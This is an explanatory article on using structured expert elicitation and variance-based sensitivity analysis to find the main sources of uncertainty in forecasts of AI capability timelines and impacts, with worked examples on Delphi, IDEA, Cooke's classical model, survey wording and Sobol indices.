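# Finding the main sources of uncertainty in AI timeline and impact forecasts with structured expert elicitation

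## What the spread of an AI forecast is and why its sources are ranked

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will gain certain capabilities and how much those systems will affect the economy and society. Most of these forecasts give a very wide range of possible values. Structured expert elicitation, a formal protocol for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability judgements, is one way to identify the sources of this uncertainty. If one or two unanswered questions account for most of the uncertainty about a date, researchers may want to study those questions first.

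A forecast by Eli Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, shows how wide the spread can be. It covers the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085 or not at all. That forecast is now outdated, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even AI that automates research will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. But its lopsided shape, in which the late dates lie much further from the median than the early ones, is common.

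Lifland's three dates summarise a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among all possible outcomes. A percentile is the date before which a given share of that probability falls. Lifland's 10th percentile is mid-2027 and the 90th is 2085. The 50th percentile is called the median. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 57.5 years apart, and 80% of the probability falls between them.

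The median usually differs from the mode, the single most likely year. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as this one does, the mode tends to come before the median. The AI Futures Project objects in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers compared the mode of its older forecast with the median of a newer one, which exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds.

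Most rankings measure spread by variance, the probability-weighted average of each outcome's squared distance from the mean. If a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, the mean is 2040, each outcome lies 10 years away, and the variance is 100. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 10 years. Variance is convenient because, under conditions set out later, the contributions of separate causes add up to the total, so an analyst can give each cause a share.

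Because variance squares each miss, it gives large misses disproportionate weight. A miss of 52.5 years, the distance from Lifland's median up to the 90th percentile, counts about 110 times as much as a miss of 5 years, the distance down to the 10th. Ranking the causes of variance in an arrival date therefore tends to mean ranking what could make AI very late, which may not be what worries the person who asked. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the variance has no finite value, and the analyst needs another quantity, such as the probability of arrival by 2035.

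### Capability, adoption and effect

Forecasts that seem to disagree are often about different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, separates technical capability, deployment and societal transformation. Capability forecasts are about what an AI system can do, adoption forecasts are about who uses it and for how much of their work, and effect forecasts are about what changes as a result, such as output, wages or the number of cyberattacks.

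An impact forecast needs estimates of what AI can do, how much it is used, and how much effect it has where it is used. For example, a very crude, invented forecast of the gain in a country's output from AI by 2035 might assume that AI can do 40% of the work, that firms use it for 25% of the work it can do, and that it saves 30% of the cost where they use it. Multiplying these numbers gives a gain of 3%. If they instead range over 20–60%, 10–50% and 10–50%, the gain runs from 0.2% when all three are at the low end to 15% when all three are at the high end. Even if the capability number were known to be 40%, the gain would still range from 0.4% to 10%.

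There is some evidence that the later links in this chain are harder to predict. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and found that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. This evidence is weak because it comes from one essay by one author.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts, sometimes more than it should. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Much of this gap probably reflects how people respond to two different questions, and little of it can count as a forecast of slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability,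 but the survey wording that the AI Futures Project quotes is about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which can happen long before anyone automates them. If machines outperform humans at every task, it is hard to see what would keep an occupation from being automatable for another 69 years.

Definitions matter more when the expected date is closer. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Under that post's definition, AI research is fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The milestones below recur in the forecasts discussed later. "Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

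| Milestone | Meaning | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | Capability |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research and make human researchers unnecessary for it; its research taste matches that of the best human researcher | Capability |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | Capability |
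| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Capability |
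| Full automation of labour | All occupations become fully automatable | Capability, though often read as adoption |
| Transformative AI | Has at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution | Effect |

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can do almost everything, and forecasters use it for several of these rows. The point of no return, which the blogger thezvi adds in *Quickly, There's No Time*, fits none of them. It is the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

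In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also changed the condition on its forecast dates, which now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Government restrictions on AI could therefore delay every milestone without proving the forecasts wrong.

### Ignorance, chance and disagreement

Part of the spread in any forecast comes from not knowing things that someone could find out. One example is uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up engineers' work. Nobody is sure of its current value. In the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding was 2, with a lower bound of about 1.04, while a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic had given an average of 4. Better measurement would narrow that range.

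Some of the spread in a forecast comes from chance. A war might cut off the supply of chips, or a recession might dry up investment, and no study finished this year can show which of these will happen. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The line between the two is blurry because it depends on what people can learn before they have to act, but the distinction matters here because research can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

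Even then, the spread shrinks only on average. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for AC. The project replied that it should in expectation, but that the spread "could easily go up". If the new data pointed to a later date, the probability would spread over more years.

The spread of a group's forecast also mixes each expert's own doubt with the differences between experts, and a pooled forecast may not show how much comes from each. Suppose two experts, Ruth and Omar, each give even odds to 2030 and 2050, because both think everything depends on whether one technical problem is solved soon. Averaging their probabilities gives even odds on the two dates and a variance of 100. If Ruth were instead certain of 2030 and Omar certain of 2050, averaging would give the same odds and the same variance.

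When Ruth and Omar are both unsure, all the spread is within-expert uncertainty. They would learn nothing about the date by talking to each other, so it is more useful to study the technical problem. When both are certain, all the spread is between-expert disagreement, and it helps to ask each of them for reasons, since at least one of them is badly overconfident. Real panels have both kinds of spread. For example, if Ruth splits her probability evenly between 2030 and 2040 and Omar splits his evenly between 2040 and 2050, the pooled variance is 50, and half of it comes from each kind.

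Lifland and Kokotajlo are a real pair of forecasters whose disagreement has shrunk. In 2021, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060 and Kokotajlo's was 2029. In January 2026, their medians were January 2035 and December 2030, about four years apart. Lifland's range for AC, a somewhat easier milestone, still covered more than half a century. If their forecasts were pooled today, nearly all the spread would be within-expert. However, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they work together and share a model.

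Models can disagree in the same way. The research institute Epoch AI compared ten forecasts from 2022 and earlier, five of which came from explicit models. One model, which used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed, had a median of 2052. Another, which extrapolated the historical rate of major research insights, had a median beyond the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff weighted each model by how much they trusted it and averaged the probabilities, which produced a median of 2089. None of the five models had a median between 2064 and 2100. Epoch AI warned that the pooled result was sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the method of averaging.

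Some disagreement remains even after forecasters clear up definitions and share evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### What makes a source dominant

An input is an uncertain quantity that a forecast depends on, and "the dominant source of uncertainty" often means the input that moves the forecast most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a group that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example from the AI Futures Model. Changing just one of that model's 33 parameters could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon is easier than the last. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it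 takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a given success rate.

"Dominant" can also mean the input that experts disagree about most. The same parameter is dominant in this sense too, since the AI Futures Project acknowledges that people strongly disagree about it and that their answers can lead to vastly different predictions. The group responded by adding other ways to locate AC, including one that extrapolates coding uplift. In that version, whether doublings accelerate matters much less, so the ranking depends on the model used as well as on the world.

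Someone with a decision to make will care about which answer would change it. Sarma and colleagues argue that investment in innovation should be continuous whatever one believes about timelines. If they are right, no answer about timelines has any value for that investment decision, even if it would narrow the spread by many years.

The three meanings can point to different inputs. For example, a government might be deciding whether to set up an AI inspection agency that would be worth the money only if AC arrives before 2032. The central forecast is 2035. Ruth and Omar consider three inputs, and an analyst varies each one while holding the others at their middle values.

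| Invented input | Range of dates for AC | Ruth's and Omar's views |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that AC requires | 2033 to 2060 | Both give the same wide range |
| Pace of improvement in algorithms | 2034 to 2040 | Ruth is sure it is fast, Omar that it is slow |
| Uplift from today's AI tools | 2030 to 2036 | Both are equally unsure |

The computation requirement moves the forecast most, by 27 years. Ruth and Omar would argue about the pace of algorithmic progress. But only today's uplift can move AC to before 2032 on its own, so the government should pay to measure it. Someone who looked only at the variance shares would have spent the money on the computation requirement instead.

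### From judgements to a choice of research

The work usually goes in this order, though many AI forecasts skip or merge steps:

1. Elicit. An analyst fixes the definitions and asks experts for percentiles, either for the milestone itself or for the inputs behind it. Lifland's forecast was a personal judgement, made without a formal protocol of this kind.
2. Combine or model. The analyst pools the experts' distributions, or feeds the distributions for the inputs into a model and runs it thousands of times with different draws, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.
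3. Divide the spread. The analyst works out how much of the variance goes with each input, and how much with differences between experts. This reaches only the spread that the experts or the model supplied. Lifland's model put the 90th percentile at 2062, and Lifland moved it to 2085 by judgement, largely to allow for unknown flaws in the model. No input accounts for those 23 years.
4. Rank. The analyst orders the sources and states which meaning of "dominant" the order uses.
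5. Choose research. A funder or research group compares what each answer would be worth with what it would cost, and with the odds of getting it in time. A source near the top of the ranking may be a poor choice if nobody knows how to study it.

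## How experts' uncertainty is turned into numbers

To represent an expert's uncertainty about when AI will automate coding, an analyst has to build a probability distribution from a handful of answers, because the expert does not have a finished one in mind. Two common tendencies distort those answers. People are usually overconfident, so the ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the truth contain it less often than that, which makes within-expert uncertainty look too small. People in groups also drift towards the views of whoever is most senior, most confident or first to speak. They stop voicing differences they have not resolved, so between-expert disagreement looks too small as well.

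### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, reduces group pressure by keeping experts anonymous. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The facilitator then reports the average or median of the last round's answers, ideally with their spread.

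*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts. According to IDM's news article *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting mass deaths. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about priorities. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

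Delphi does little to reduce overconfidence. An expert may widen a range after reading other people's reasons, but may also narrow it after seeing that others gave similar answers, even if nobody on the panel knows much.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with more room for discussion. Its name stands for its four stages, which *A framework for the estimation of treatment costs of cardiovascular conditions* describes in a study with clinicians:

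1. Investigate. Experts answer the questions individually and give their reasons.
2. Discuss. They see one another's anonymised answers, with a visual summary, and compare their thinking.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second, final answer.
4. Aggregate. The analyst averages the second answers, and the experts can check the result and correct any remaining misunderstandings.

The IDEA protocol's question format is meant to reduce overconfidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, used a four-step question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then the chance that the true value lies between the two limits. Giving the limits first makes it harder to settle on a best guess and then add a narrow margin on either side.

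For example, an analyst might ask how many times larger the biggest AI training run will be a year from now. An expert gives a lowest value of 2, a highest value of 5 and a best guess of 3, and is 60% confident that the true value falls between 2 and 5. Other experts will have chosen different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches every range to the same level, such as 90%. Multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60 gives a range of 1.5 to 6. This method is only a convention, and the expert might have put the upper limit at 10 if asked for a 90% range.

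Experts in an IDEA panel do not have to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to identify emerging issues, participants discussed what the terms meant and the reasons for their scores, but they did not seek consensus, and the scores stayed anonymous in both rounds. The same paper notes that IDEA performed well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a group that helped develop IDEA, reports accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. This is encouraging, but predictions about replication are easier to check than a date for AI that may lie decades away, and experts on replication have many past cases to learn from.

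Delphi and IDEA both end with a formula that combines the experts' separate answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* contrasts this mathematical aggregation with behavioural aggregation, in which the experts agree on a joint answer themselves. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) uses behavioural aggregation. Experts first read a shared file of evidence and practise on other questions. Each then privately gives plausible limits, a median and quartiles (the values that, with the median, divide the probability into four equal parts), and a facilitator displays everyone's probability curves together. After discussing the differences, the group chooses one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator then states some of its implications, such as a 5% chance that an AI milestone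 takes more than 30 years, and the experts can object.

Reading back what a distribution implies can show the experts that its range is too narrow. The group's only protections against a dominant member are the facilitator's skill and the private first answers. SHELF produces a single distribution, so an analyst who wants to measure disagreement between experts has to keep their private curves.

### Cooke's classical model

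Roger Cooke's classical model measures overconfidence directly. The analyst asks each expert test questions, often called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. The expert answers each with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the range of possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

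Suppose Ruth and Omar each answer ten test questions. From lowest to highest, Ruth's four bins contain 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the true answers. Her ranges should have held 90% of the true answers but missed half, and most of those misses were because her estimates were too high. Omar's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1, so his ranges missed two.

To score them, the analyst first measures how far each expert's observed shares, s, lie from the expected shares, p:

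D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For Ruth, D is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.617. Nearly all of it comes from the four answers in the lowest bin. The analyst then multiplies D by twice the number of questions to get 12.3. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, this product roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. The calibration score is the probability of a value at least this large, which for Ruth is about 0.006. Omar's D is 0.044, and his score is about 0.83, the highest that ten questions allow.

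The score is therefore a p-value. Ruth's 0.006 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about six times in a thousand, not that there is a 0.6% chance that she is well calibrated.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, compared with an even spread over the whole range of possible values. If the possible values run from 0 to 100, and Ruth typically gives 40, 50 and 60 as her percentiles while Omar gives 20, 50 and 80, Ruth gets the higher information score. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

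| | Answers per bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 4% |
| Omar | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 96% |

Ruth's ranges are five times as informative, but her calibration score is about 130 times lower, so Omar gets nearly all the weight. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions of interest. The analyst may also set a cutoff below which an expert's weight falls to zero, and a cutoff of 0.01 would remove Ruth. Group pressure is a smaller problem with this method because experts can answer separately and never need to agree.

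Two kinds of study support the method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and a colleague, Goossens, compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on both scores on technical questions, so the scores reflect expertise. Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights and with the best expert alone. But they judged the results by calibration multiplied by information, which is also how the weights are set, and they used the same test questions for both. As the 2022 paper points out, this may have favoured Cooke's method, and it does not show how well the weights work on new questions. A fairer test would compute the weights from some of the questions and score the pooled forecast on the rest.

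*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) lists two further criticisms. The first is that calibration is not a proper scoring rule, so experts don't always do best on average by reporting what they believe. With ten questions, a cynical expert could raise their score by giving absurdly high percentiles for one question and absurdly low ones for another, which would put one answer in each outer bin. The second is that the weights depend heavily on which test questions the analyst picks. If one of Omar's ten answers moved from the third bin to the first, his score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.31.

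Equal weights avoid these problems. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that assigning weights adds uncertainty. But equal weights would give Ruth as much influence as Omar, even though the true answers fell outside half of her ranges.

### Test questions for AI

For AI, an analyst could base test questions on existing facts that the experts have not seen, such as the results of an unpublished evaluation or next month's figures on how many firms use AI. Questions about events a few months away also work if the analyst can wait for the outcomes. Standing panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, will supply more test questions as the outcomes of their forecasts become known.

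It is unclear how well performance on these questions predicts the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Someone who is well calibrated about next quarter's benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether AI can replace a company's whole research staff, and nobody can check until that milestone is reached.

Many questions about AI depend on the overall pace of progress. If progress is faster than people expected, it will probably be faster on most benchmarks at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* shows that a single shared surprise like this can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score.

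In the extreme case, all ten answers always land in the same bin. Even if that is one of the wide middle bins, the expert's score is only about 0.001, which is worse than Ruth's. If it is an outer bin, the score is less than one in a trillion. The experts who score highest may be those who happened to lean in the direction of the surprise. The paper proposes a correction for this dependence. An analyst can also choose test questions whose answers have different causes, such as questions about chip production, electricity supply, company spending and new laws, alongside benchmark scores.

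### Fitting curves and pooling them

Most experts give only three points, and the analyst has to fit a curve to them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, the original analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

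Adamczewski traced the worst fits to the original measure of error, which treats a step from 90% to 99.98% as small even though 99.98% leaves almost no doubt. Using curves that pass exactly through all three points fixed the problem for individual respondents but made little difference to the pooled forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of pooling method matters more. In the earlier example, where Ruth was certain of 2030 and Omar of 2050, averaging their probabilities gave a variance of 100. Averaging their dates instead gives 2040 with a variance of zero. The experts disagree as much as before, but the forecast no longer includes any of that disagreement. The pooling method will therefore affect any later ranking of the sources of uncertainty.

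Averaging dates doesn't work on the survey data because a few people gave enormous numbers. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations. The median answer was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000.

Another option is to average the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two experts give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric one falls to 1.0%. The extra weight is sensible if the expert has grounds for 0.1%, but harmful if the expert is overconfident. In this survey, many curves were so close to 0 or 1 that a few of them would have determined the result on their own.

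That left Adamczewski with two usable methods, the mean and the median of everyone's probabilities for each year. The median always gave a more concentrated forecast. If most respondents think an event is almost impossible by 2040, the median is close to zero no matter how likely the others think it is, whereas the mean includes their answers. The next table compares the original method with Adamczewski's preferred one, which takes the median and merges the questions about tasks and occupations.

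| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original analysts published a median of 2116 for occupations, slightly later than the 2110 in the table. The 20% and 80% dates are 79 years apart for tasks, 792 years apart for occupations, and 55 years apart for the two combined. Combining such different answers would normally widen the gap, so taking the median must be the main reason it narrowed. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was better than the mean.

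Adamczewski recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents' answers, so that disagreement stays visible. For automation by 2048, that range ran from a 1% to a 60% chance. Earlier charts had shown a 95% confidence band around the average curve. This band was narrow because thousands of people had answered, and readers could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

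### Inputs that move together

When a forecast combines several inputs, the analyst also has to ask whether they are correlated. Most people cannot state a correlation directly, but they can answer a conditional question such as "Suppose you learn that computing power grew faster than your median estimate. What is the chance that algorithms also improved faster than your median estimate?"

An answer of 50% means the expert sees no link. If the two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the probability equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. An answer of 70% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.59. If each input alone gives the arrival date a standard deviation of 10 years, and their effects add, the variance is 200 when the inputs are unrelated and about 318 with this correlation, so an analyst who assumed independence would miss more than a third of the variance.

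The number of questions experts must answer grows quickly when many inputs affect one another. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, needs a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so a yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks would do better, they write, but it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers for them from experts.

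### Effects of wording

The AI Impacts surveys give reason to doubt an assumption behind all these methods, that an expert has a reasonably stable opinion to report. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which went out in December 2024 and whose results appeared in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

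In the AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that outperform humans at all tasks and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. This gap of 56 years is down from 69 in the 2023 survey. Differences between the people who answered each question are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns questions at random. Delays in adoption should not explain it either, since in 2023 both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

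The two questions differ in more than their definitions. Adamczewski notes that in the 2023 version, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may remind people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about "every task". The researchers who ran the 2024 survey find it unclear why the gap is so large, but suggest that the definitions and the framing of the questions explain part of it.

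Another change of wording had a large effect in 2023. Half of the respondents gave the year by which the chance of an event would reach a stated level, and the others gave the chance that it would happen by a stated year. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

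Some of the apparent disagreement between experts in the pooled survey therefore comes from question wording. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject unstable or undefined. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, an analyst can estimate the effect of wording by comparing the groups. Wording also affects the answers in a survey that uses only one version of a question, but an analyst can't detect the effect from those answers alone.

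Readers often see only one of the answers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

Changes between surveys are probably more reliable than the dates themselves, because the questions have stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median date for all tasks was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If the wording pushes answers in the same direction in every survey, it cannot explain this shift. A change in who answered might explain some of it, since AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023.

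The 2024 answers are two years old, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The forecasts are better evidence of how wording affects experts' answers than of when AI will automate everything.

### A risk model with human and simulated experts

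*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate harm from AI, mainly in cyberattacks. It breaks each representative scenario into parts instead of asking experts for the total damage. The parts are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that each tactic in an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

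In an invented scenario, 100 groups each try 10 attacks a year. All three tactics in an attack must work, and their probabilities of success are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so 4% of attacks succeed. If each successful attack causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $40 million a year. An AI system that raised the last probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the expected damage.

Murray and colleagues first estimate this baseline with little or no use of AI. They then choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark, and ask experts how each part of the scenario would change at a given score. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval. The analysts fit distributions to these answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation across experts and inputs to produce a distribution of total damage. One purpose is to find the largest sources of uncertainty so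 that new evaluations can target them.

Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as simulated experts, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts. This is cheap, and an analyst could ask the models hundreds of questions, more than a human panel would answer. But models that agree with human experts can still be wrong, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to test either the models or the experts against.

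Simulated experts are also far from independent, because copies of one model share their training even if each is told to play a different specialist. If the errors of any two simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 of them reduces the error variance by only about 20%, compared with 99% for 100 independent experts. The spread among the copies may mostly reflect their instructions and random variation in their answers, so it is a poor substitute for between-expert disagreement. Test questions could help measure the simulated experts' calibration, but only if the answers were not in the training data.

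Jackson and colleagues raise broader doubts about AI risk models, based on a workshop with 22 experts. Methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering depend on analysts being able to list the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail, or help people do harm, in ways that nobody has listed, and more careful elicitation will not add a missing scenario. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Murray and another developer of the 2025 method co-wrote the workshop paper, so these doubts come partly from people who want such models to succeed.

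One response is to ask for less precision, as in a method by Wisakanto and others that Murray and colleagues describe. Assessors place each risk in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. This suits experts who can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk but not a 4% risk from a 5% one. It also gives an analyst less information for dividing the remaining spread among its causes. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their own method works for more diffuse effects, such as disruption of the labour market, so it cannot yet replace direct forecasts of AI's effect on the economy.

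## How the spread is divided among uncertain inputs

Sensitivity analysis divides a forecast's spread among its inputs. The most common version measures that spread as variance.

Suppose an AI milestone will arrive once effective compute has grown by G orders of magnitude from today's level. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. G is either 2 or 6, a factor of 100 or a million. Effective compute grows by r orders of magnitude per year, where r is either 0.5 or 1, so the milestone is T = G/r years away. G and r are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its values, so the four possible values of T are equally likely.

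| Years to the milestone | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| G = 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The mean is 6 years. The squared distances from it are 4, 16, 36 and 0, and their average, the variance, is 14.

### The law of total variance

If someone learns that G is 2, the milestone is 2 or 4 years away, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1. If G turns out to be 6, the milestone is 6 or 12 years away, with an average of 9 and a variance of 9. Learning G therefore leaves a variance of 5 on average. The other 9 of the original 14 is the variance of the two averages, 3 and 9, around the overall mean of 6. The general rule is the law of total variance:

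Var(T) = Var(E[T | G]) + E[Var(T | G)]

Here E[T | G] is the average of T once G is known, and Var(T | G) is the variance that remains. In the example, 14 = 9 + 5.

To derive the law, split each case's distance from the overall mean into two steps:

T − E[T] = (T − E[T | G]) + (E[T | G] − E[T])

For the 12-year case this is 6 = 3 + 3. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each step plus twice their product. The products average to zero because, for any given value of G, the second step is fixed and the first steps average to zero. The averages of the two squares remain, and these are the two terms of the law. The derivation requires finite variance but does not require the inputs to be independent.

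The same law separates within-expert uncertainty from between-expert disagreement. When Ruth's and Omar's forecasts overlapped at 2040, half of the pooled variance was the variance of their two means, and the other half was the average of their individual variances.

The AI Futures Project warns that new data can widen a forecast, and that can happen here too. Learning that r is 0.5 leaves the milestone either 4 or 12 years away and raises the variance from 14 to 16. *Moment Independent Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, 2012) gives another example, in which fully learning one input raises the variance of a skewed output. Someone who learns how fast AI is progressing knows more than before, even if the variance rises, so variance is an imperfect measure of ignorance.

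### First-order and total indices

An input's first-order Sobol index is the fraction of the variance that someone can expect to remove by learning that input alone. It is named after Ilya Sobol, who set out the full method in 1993. For G it is

S_G = Var(E[T | G]) / Var(T) = 9/14, or 64%.

For r, the two averages are 8 and 4, which have a variance of 4, so its index is 4/14, or 29%.

The two indices add up to 13/14. The remaining 1/14, or 7%, comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Slow progress adds 2 years if the gap is small but 6 years if it is large. If it always added the average of 4 years, the four cases would be 5, 1, 11 and 7 years instead of 4, 2, 12 and 6. Each is off by one year, so the interaction has a variance of 1.

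An input's total index includes its interactions. It is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if everyone knew all the other inputs. For G, the remaining variance is 16 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 1. The average is 10, so the total index of G is 10/14, or 71%. The total index of r is 5/14, or 36%. These add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows that whenever inputs are independent, first-order indices add up to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1, and both sums equal 1 only if there are no interactions.

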